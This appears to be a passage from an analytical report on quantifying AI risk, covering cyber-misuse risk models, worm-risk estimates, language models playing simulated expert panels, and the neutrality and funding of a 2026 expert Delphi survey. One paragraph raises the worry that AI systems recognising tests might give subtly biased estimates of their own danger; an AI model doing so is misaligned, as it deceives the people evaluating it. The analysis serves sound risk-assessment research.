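In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A single scenario required up to 50 estimates per expert in each of two rounds, each with a range and a reason. The human panel therefore estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet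 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. In some of these, AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more costly.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large firms and espionage by states. The reason given in the language model's answers was that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the shape of its ranges. The baseline ranges had long upper tails, which raise an average, and the language model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones, so the average could fall even if the best guess hardly changed. A reader who saw only the totals might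 have concluded that AI makes espionage less damaging.

Both kinds of panel estimated the ransomware scenario for small firms, so their answers can be compared directly. The language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. When the simulation combined the estimates, the humans' figure for the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the language model's. Multiplication could widen the gap this much, because if three factors are each 70 per cent lower, their product is 97 per cent lower.

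The human answers had faults too. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The researchers could spot these faults because the questions were narrow, whereas a survey of only overall probabilities would not have revealed them.

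Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help compare priorities within cybersecurity. Comparisons may be safer than totals. In the fraud example, a measure that halves the chance that a fraud succeeds, and changes nothing else, halves the expected loss whether that loss is $7.5 million or $480 million.

### A conditional question about computer worms

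A worm is a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, studies worms that destroy data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya. Its model splits the risk into attackers' ability to build such a worm, their willingness to release it, and the damage it would do. A small pilot panel of cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records supplied estimates.

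The study identified one very difficult task as the main obstacle to building such worms. In a scenario where AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to do this task, the panel's median probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. The median expected damage from all such attacks rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

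Like the questions in METR's pilot survey, this one separates the effects of a development from its likelihood. It is also useful to AI companies, which can test whether their systems have the ability in question. But a forecast also requires an estimate of how likely the ability is to spread. Suppose the probability of a $10 billion attack is 4 per cent without the ability and 12 per cent with it. Someone who thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the ability will spread should put the overall probability at 6 per cent (0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4), while someone who puts that chance at 75 per cent should arrive at 10 per cent.

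The sample was too small to give the exact multiples much weight. The direction is more convincing, since the panel members were estimating what would follow if an obstacle were removed. They disagreed about which policies to adopt for releasing and safeguarding AI systems.

### Language models as panellists

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, went further and ran a whole Delphi process with language models. The models played five imaginary experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and the mediator who summarised their answers between rounds. All the runs in the paper cost about $530, while a Delphi study with people typically takes months.

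Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method against known benchmark scores. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the simulated panel the other systems' scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, the correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98 on three benchmarks, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other systems' scores.

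The panels' estimates drew on prior information about the systems. When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of the systems and the benchmarks, the correlations within each type of task fell sharply and became negative on two benchmarks.

This is good evidence that language models can place an AI system among familiar ones. Estimating the harm from future AI is harder because it requires going beyond known cases. On one benchmark, the panels did worst on a system that outperformed every other system they had seen. The ranges they gave were also too narrow, containing the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

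#### Why agreement with people does not show accuracy

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated an earlier study led by Malcolm Murray, in which two panels of human experts estimated how likely attackers were to complete one stage of an attack using increasingly capable AI. The two panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by only 5.0 points.

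GPT-5.1 was therefore at least 11.6 points away from Panel B on average (16.6 − 5.0). If Panel B was nearer the truth, GPT-5.1 was closer to the less accurate panel. Nobody has measured the true probabilities, so the comparison cannot show which panel was right. Claude Opus 4.1 differed from Panel A by 12.8 points, so the degree of agreement also depends on which language model a researcher uses.

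Experts and language models could agree perfectly and still both be wrong, because the models learn from the reports that experts read and write and may repeat the field's mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat agreement with experts as supporting evidence, not proof.

Simulated experts played by the same language model are not independent of each other. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study, the estimates of different experts played by one model differed by 2.4 points per task before discussion and only 0.5 points afterwards. The estimates of the same expert played by different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. Five experts played by one model are therefore more like one person giving five answers than like a panel. An organiser would learn more about how uncertain the estimates are by running several models.

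The written reasons for estimates do not always explain why the estimates differ. In the ransomware study, the median estimate of the number of attackers at the most capable level of AI was 30 from the human experts, 27 from GPT-5.1 and 175 from Claude Opus 4.1, against a baseline of 10. Both language models listed the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but used very different ceilings.

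Jackson and colleagues also worry that it would be circular to have AI systems estimate the danger from systems like themselves. As these systems become more capable and better at recognising tests, their answers might be biased in ways that are hard to detect. Policymakers may also trust AI forecasts less than human ones, even when both are equally accurate. Workshop participants still wanted researchers to investigate simulated experts, because few people know enough about both AI and a field such as cybersecurity or biology.

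### What narrower questions gain

The clearest benefit is that a researcher can trace a disagreement to its source. In the ransomware study, the simulated panels' estimates of the average ransom were far below the human experts'. According to the briefing, 30 per cent of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000 on average. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask only about victims who paid, every simulated expert started within 6 per cent of $550,000.

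The same case shows how discussion can make an answer worse. Under the original wording, one expert played by Claude Opus 4.1 had read the question as the human panel did and answered $575,000. After seeing that the group's average was much lower, it cut its estimate to $275,000. With a human panel, the organisers might never have found out why, and could not have rerun the study within hours.

Being able to repeat an elicitation quickly also helps when evidence changes. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. When they added observations made since 2018, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11 to 28 per cent. The test shows that the estimates respond to new evidence, but Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that it shows they changed by the right amount.

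Workshop participants generally agreed that modellers should revise their estimates not just on fixed dates but whenever something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system or a new kind of attack. A panel of 272 people cannot easily revise its estimates this way.

### What the chain leaves out

A model covers only the routes to harm that its builders thought of. Suppose there are three independent ways to carry out an attack, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. A model that includes only one of them gives a probability of 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one would work is 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³). Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods therefore produce something like a lower bound on risk. A lower bound may be enough to show that a danger deserves attention, but not to show that a system is safe.

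Other simplifications push estimates upwards. SaferAI's models assume that defenders do not respond as attackers start using AI, which probably overstates the damage, at least in the longer run. Because there are errors in both directions, the total may not be a lower bound.

Narrower questions do not necessarily improve the estimates. An expert who estimates a whole stage of an attack can draw on experience of how such attacks usually end, including by routes that no one has written down. Murray and colleagues point out that a modeller who spells out the routes will inevitably miss some. Experts may also imagine different methods for different questions, so that the combined result describes an attack nobody had in mind. Small errors also compound. If an expert overestimates each of ten probabilities by a tenth, their product is about 2.6 times the correct value.

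So the calculated total may not be better than the same experts' direct estimate. If a type of fraud became very profitable, more criminals would attempt it and victims would spend more on defence. An expert estimating next year's total losses can allow for both changes, which a formula with fixed factors leaves out. Modellers could also ask the experts for the total directly and compare it with the calculated one. A large gap would suggest that the calculation omits something important or that the experts had not thought their direct answer through.

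Researchers can't check the totals against past AI catastrophes, but they can test single links. For example, they can give some novices access to an AI system and compare their success at a task with that of novices without it. They can also check which inputs affect the result most. These checks can expose a bad model, but a model that passes them could still give the wrong total.

### Can these models compare different kinds of risk?

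Narrower questions and simulated experts cannot yet improve the estimates, except perhaps for a few scenarios of the same type. The nine cyber models all measure damage in dollars, so their results are in the same unit, but this measure leaves out deaths and psychological harm. A model of biological attacks would presumably count deaths, so comparing it with the cyber models would again require putting a dollar value on a life.

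Uneven coverage could also reverse the ranking of risks. Suppose cyberattacks will cost $4 billion and biological attacks $10 billion, and that the cyber models cover three-quarters of the loss while the biological models cover only a fifth. The modelled totals would be $3 billion and $2 billion, so cyberattacks would wrongly rank first. Cybersecurity has long records and established lists of attack methods, but loss of control over AI has no past cases from which to judge how much a model has missed.

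The workshop's participants expected the field to need several models of each risk, built on different assumptions. If the models disagree about the total harm from a danger but agree on which of two safeguards would prevent more of it, a government can use that agreement to choose between the safeguards. The agreement is little help in deciding whether to spend the money on a different danger.

Many AI risks may never fit a model built as a chain of events. Murray and colleagues believe their method could extend from cyberattacks to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but they make no such claim for bias or labour market disruption. The workshop paper leaves out the same two subjects. A cyberattack has a beginning, a series of stages and a victim, while discrimination or gradual job loss comes from millions of separate decisions. Competitive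 dynamics and power centralisation, two of the five risks that the 2026 Delphi panel rated most severe, would also be hard to model this way, so a ranking based only on such models would probably have to omit them.

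## Can the body that runs the survey be neutral?

Whichever method a team uses to produce the estimates, it has to decide what to ask, whom to ask and what to tell the public, even if it leaves the ratings to a panel. Whether it can make these decisions neutrally depends on what "neutral" means.

### Three meanings of neutral

A **disinterested** evaluator has no stake in the result, so its income and its members' careers don't depend on which risk ranks first. An **uncommitted** evaluator has no prior view about which risk is worst. An **even-handed** evaluator follows a procedure that treats all answers alike, and would publish a dull result as prominently as an alarming one. An evaluator can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a judge may think the defendant guilty after the first day and still run the trial fairly. Another judge may have no opinion about a lawsuit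 but own shares in the company that is suing.

Delegating the ratings to a panel helps most with bias from prior views, because the organisers' opinions no longer feed directly into the ratings. But panellists have opinions too, so the panel as a whole has no overall leaning only if those opinions roughly balance.

Panellists still have financial and career interests. Using more panellists dilutes an interest that only a few of them have, such as a job at a particular AI company, but not one that nearly all of them share. For example, people who work on AI risk are more likely to keep their funding if the public takes AI risk seriously, which could push up all 24 estimates.

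A panel cannot make the procedure even-handed, because the organisers write it. If the panellists in the 2026 Delphi study had given every risk a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the team might have reported either that no risk reached 10 per cent or that all 24 exceeded 1 per cent.

### What the organisers still decide

Saeri and colleagues considered NIST's categories and the risk tiers in the EU's AI Act, but chose a taxonomy that the core team had helped to write. They found the alternatives too narrow, too closely tied to particular regulations or divided at the wrong level of detail. These are good reasons, but the choice affected even the vote on top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8 per cent of panellists, followed by disinformation and influence at 22.1 per cent and the loss of a shared sense of reality at 21.6 per cent. If the list had combined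 the last two, up to 43.7 per cent would have picked the merged risk. It would probably have come first, unless more than three-quarters of those who picked the loss of shared reality had also picked disinformation.

**The admission rule.** An energy engineer who had never worked on AI risk could not join the panel, even to rate environmental harm, which had only 34 raters. With pragmatic mitigations, those raters gave it a 12 per cent chance of becoming catastrophic. If 20 engineers had joined them and said 5 per cent, the average would have been:

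(34 × 12 + 20 × 5) ÷ 54 = 9.4 per cent

Only four risks, instead of five, would then have stayed above 10 per cent with mitigations. Nobody asked real engineers, who might have given a higher figure.

**The time horizon.** The team chose five years because three might have tied panellists too closely to what AI can do now, while ten or fifteen would have added a lot of uncertainty. The period can decide which of two risks ranks higher, as in this invented example:

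| Risk | Chance of catastrophe each year | Over three years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3% | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| Growing | 1% in the first year, then doubling annually | 6.9% | 28.0% |

A survey with a longer time horizon gives more weight to dangers that grow as AI improves, relative to dangers that already exist. The choice of horizon therefore affects the old dispute between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about future catastrophes.

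Saeri and colleagues used a 10 per cent threshold in their headline. They could just as truthfully have said that all 24 risks had more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, or that only two had more than a 20 per cent chance. They explain many of their design decisions in a supplement, but not why they chose 10 per cent over 5 or 20.

Saeri and colleagues end by calling for "urgent, concrete action rather than further delay" and for measures such as regulation, liability and mandatory insurance. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the findings were "a call to arms", since the nuclear and aviation industries would not tolerate risks that high. But those industries would not tolerate a 1 per cent chance of a million deaths either, and the survey's percentage format discouraged much lower answers, so the comparison would have supported a call to arms after almost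 any result. Action may well be right, but the case for it doesn't depend much on this panel's answers.

People could draw different conclusions from the same numbers. The panel estimated about a 14 per cent chance that governance failure would cause a catastrophe. A sceptic might take that as a reason not to rely on regulators. Someone worried about power centralisation might oppose strict licensing because the largest companies can most easily afford to comply with it.

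### Who paid for the 2026 study

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, one of the country's largest banks, funded the study. According to the funding statement, the bank "reviewed the design" but did not influence how the team collected, analysed, interpreted or reported the data. Two of the 188 listed authors work for the bank, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that two of the bank's staff joined the panel.

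Two panellists could not have changed the averages much. If both had rated environmental harm, the risk with the fewest raters, and put its chance of catastrophe 50 percentage points higher than they believed, the average would have risen by about three points. For fraud, which had 93 raters, it would have risen by about one point.

The design review matters more, because the team chose the categories, the admission rule and the time horizon at that stage. A bank also buys AI systems from other companies, so it would benefit if regulators held developers responsible for failures instead of the firms that use their products. The panel did give developers of general-purpose AI some of the highest responsibility ratings. Nothing suggests that the bank steered it towards this answer, and panellists gave sensible reasons for it. But Saeri and colleagues do not say what the bank commented on or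 whether they changed anything in response. Publishing the bank's comments would settle the question.

The team reports several safeguards:

- **Anonymity.** The team collected answers anonymously and reported them only in combined form. This lets an employee of an AI company criticise the industry without fear of her employer. It does not keep a self-interested answer out of the average, and it makes such an answer harder to spot.
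- **Open data.** Anyone can recalculate the results, but nobody can recover answers to questions the team did not ask, or from people it did not admit.
- **No role for interested parties in design or analysis.** The five core members declare no competing interests, and they say that no author with such interests helped to design the study or analyse the data. This guards against manipulation of the results, but the bank still reviewed the design.

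The core members' declaration is accurate if "competing interests" means a direct financial gain from the findings. A broader definition would include the laboratory's other income. Between 2020 and 2025, the American funder Open Philanthropy gave MIT four grants, totalling about $20.3 million, for research on AI trends. The grants were part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy says the largest, $13.3 million, was for Thompson to hire staff and expand his laboratory. There is no evidence that this money paid for the Delphi study. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Thoughts on this $16.7M AI safety grant* objected to calling these "AI Safety" grants, since they paid for modelling trends in AI and computing.

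Still, a laboratory that receives such grants has some reason to keep AI risk prominent. Medical journals commonly ask authors to list relevant grants from the previous three years, even if they did not fund the study. Under that rule, Thompson would probably have disclosed at least the 2025 grant.

Many panellists are also co-authors. Co-authorship credits them for their work and lets readers see who many of the experts were, but it also gives them a reason to promote the paper. TagTeam's *Priority AI risks* (2026) reproduces a message in which one of them, Mark Esposito, recommended the paper as directly relevant to policy. Readers may also take a list of 188 names as 188 endorsements of the policy conclusions, although most of the authors contributed ratings and comments.

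### Who else could do the job

Universities are not the only possible evaluators, but each alternative has its own weaknesses:

| Evaluator | Independence | Expertise | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | No AI product to sell, but they need grants | Research methods; panels supply the rest | Critics can check published data |
| Forecasting institutes | Similar, sometimes with the same donors | Probabilities and scoring | Outcomes test their short-range forecasts |
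| Government AI institutes | Independent of companies, but not of ministers | Testing advanced systems, especially for security | Ministers and legislatures |
| International AI Safety Report | Advisers from many countries, with British government support | Broad scientific knowledge | Several governments, but no single electorate |
| AI companies | Weakest, since they assess their own products | Best knowledge of their own systems | Shareholders, and regulators where the law allows |

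**Forecasting institutes** are the most used to having their mistakes exposed. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal criticised how the Forecasting Research Institute had reported its panel's answers about rapid AI progress. The institute's staff checked the article for factual errors and corrected their own report. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that questioning the same experts repeatedly, as the institute does with this panel, may show which of them respond best to new evidence.

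These organisations are less independent of each other than they look. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes a grant of about $1.1 million for the Institute's panel. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a donation of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The same donor has therefore supported Thompson's laboratory, the Institute's panel and Epoch AI. A field with one dominant donor is vulnerable to that donor's opinions and changes of plan, even if it wants only accurate answers. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund.

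**Government institutes** don't need donors, but ministers can change which risks they study. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later, the US government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An institute told to leave out bias cannot fairly rank it against cyberattacks, however good its scientists are.

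The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on many risks without ranking them or recommending policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree to support it. Its second edition came out in February 2026. The report is not fully separate from the MIT team. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, both editions cite the team's work, and Bengio praises the AI Risk Repository on the team's website. Agreement between the report and the Delphi study would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected sources.

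AI companies disagree about which risks their safety frameworks should track. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in its framework for severe risks. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. Both companies know a great deal about AI, so their opposite decisions suggest that such choices depend on more than technical knowledge. Companies can also weaken their commitments. Saeri and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its main safety pledge when discussing how self-regulation may fail. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI limits this freedom by naming four risks that signatories must assess.

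A university group or forecasting institute is probably the best choice to run a ranking, because it can include risks that a minister or company would prefer to leave out. Government institutes and companies should supply the test results that outsiders cannot get.

### Can the science itself be free of values?

Even a disinterested organiser would face an objection that the philosopher Richard Rudner raised in 1953. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis beyond all doubt, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we should be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their scientific work.

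The 10 per cent line illustrates his point. Suppose a safety measure would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion. If the measure costs $2 billion, it is worth taking when the probability of the catastrophe is above 2 per cent, but if it costs $30 billion, the probability must be above 30 per cent. A 10 per cent line is right only if the catastrophe would cost ten times as much as preventing it.

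Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. The Delphi team largely followed this advice by publishing the panel's full spread of probabilities. But Rudner had anticipated the reply, and argued that anyone who reports a probability has accepted that the evidence supports that figure. Saeri and colleagues, for example, had to decide how many raters were enough for a stable result, and chose a minimum of ten per risk.

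In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. She discussed studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers at different times and disagreed about which showed cancer. If a pathologist counts doubtful cases as cancer, regulators may restrict a chemical needlessly, and if she doesn't, they may leave people exposed. Survey organisers face a similar choice between the mean, which risks false alarms, and the median, which may hide a warning that only a few experts can give.

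Gregor Betz defended value-free science in 2013 by arguing that scientists can hedge their claims until hardly anyone could reasonably doubt them. One such claim is that the 120 panellists who rated dangerous capabilities gave catastrophe an average probability of 21.5 per cent. But a minister wants to know how likely the catastrophe is, and this claim only describes what the panellists estimated.

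Douglas's solution seems more practical. She holds that values may affect how much evidence scientists demand but can never count as evidence. On this view, an organiser who thinks a missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm may publish a warning on weak evidence, as long as she discloses that reason, but she may not raise the estimate to make people act.

#### The honest broker

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes advice from advocacy. If a visitor asks where to eat, an advocate recommends one restaurant, while an honest broker describes what is available and lets the visitor choose. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to "stealth" advocates, who present their own recommendation as if it followed from the science alone. He also thinks a committee with varied views is better placed than an individual to act as a broker.

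The MIT team came close to acting as a broker when it published an unranked catalogue and, later, the panel's full spread of answers. It became an advocate when it called for laws and treaties. Advocacy is legitimate, but MIT credits its policy conclusions to the experts. As a broker, the team could have set out several policies, including some it disliked, and explained which of the panel's estimates counted for or against each one. The weakness in Pielke's model is that no broker can describe every option, so somebody still has to choose which ones to include.

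### Who answers for the ranking?

Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", a term from the writer Dan Davies, in which so many people share responsibility that nobody really holds it. They apply it to the companies and governments that should deal with AI risks, but an expert panel can have the same effect on the choice of priorities. If a minister cuts spending to combat AI-assisted fraud because the panel ranked it low, victims may ask who made the decision. The minister can point to the experts. The organisers can reply that they only reported the panel's answers, and each panellist can say she was one of many and never recommended a cut.

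There is a serious danger that decision-makers will use a panel to avoid responsibility, but they can also do so without one, by saying that nobody knows how large the risks are. They lose that excuse once an estimate is published. If experts give a danger a 21 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, a minister who does nothing about it has to explain why. The effect of delegation therefore depends on whether the minister must give her own reasons. She remains responsible for her decision if she has to state which value judgements she made and why the ranking justified it.

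### Four ways to make the procedure fairer

**Preregistration** means publishing the plan for a study before collecting the data. In medicine, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later. The drop is striking, though other things changed as well. Saeri and colleagues do not mention a preregistered plan. Such a plan could have settled in advance the 10 per cent line and the definition of consensus, which the paper and its supplement state differently. But preregistration would not stop organisers from choosing a slanted list of risks.

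Results can depend heavily on who analyses the data. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card to nearly three times the odds. Other researchers could now do the same with the Delphi data, with little effort, and see which parts of the ranking stay the same, but they would still have to work with the original questions and panellists.

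**Joint design by opponents** would have people who disagree write the survey questions together. Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration between such people to resolve disputes that their study could not. The Forecasting Research Institute's attempt at this barely changed anyone's estimates of AI risk, but opponents can help to design a survey without agreeing on the answers. A researcher who studies discrimination and one who studies loss of control could settle the categories, the time horizon and the headline figures before either knew the results. Each would notice choices that favoured the other. People without a representative would still be neglected, and the two camps could agree on a list that suited both.

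**Mixed funding** makes an evaluator less dependent on any one interest. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices were about 27 per cent more likely than other studies to report favourable results. Standard quality checks did not explain the difference, so good methods alone may not be enough to prevent bias. One model is the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and car makers set up and jointly funded in 1980 to study air pollution. When industry disputed two influential studies linking fine particles to early death, the institute had independent researchers reanalyse the data. In 2000 they largely confirmed the original findings, and critics could not easily dismiss the result because the car industry had helped to pay for the work.

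A similar institute for AI could take money from governments, AI companies, firms that use AI, and charities. Its funders might still share an interest, such as keeping the most expensive remedies off the agenda. A future Delphi study would probably benefit most from having opponents design it together, because they would then share in the choices that neither open data nor a second analysis can correct.
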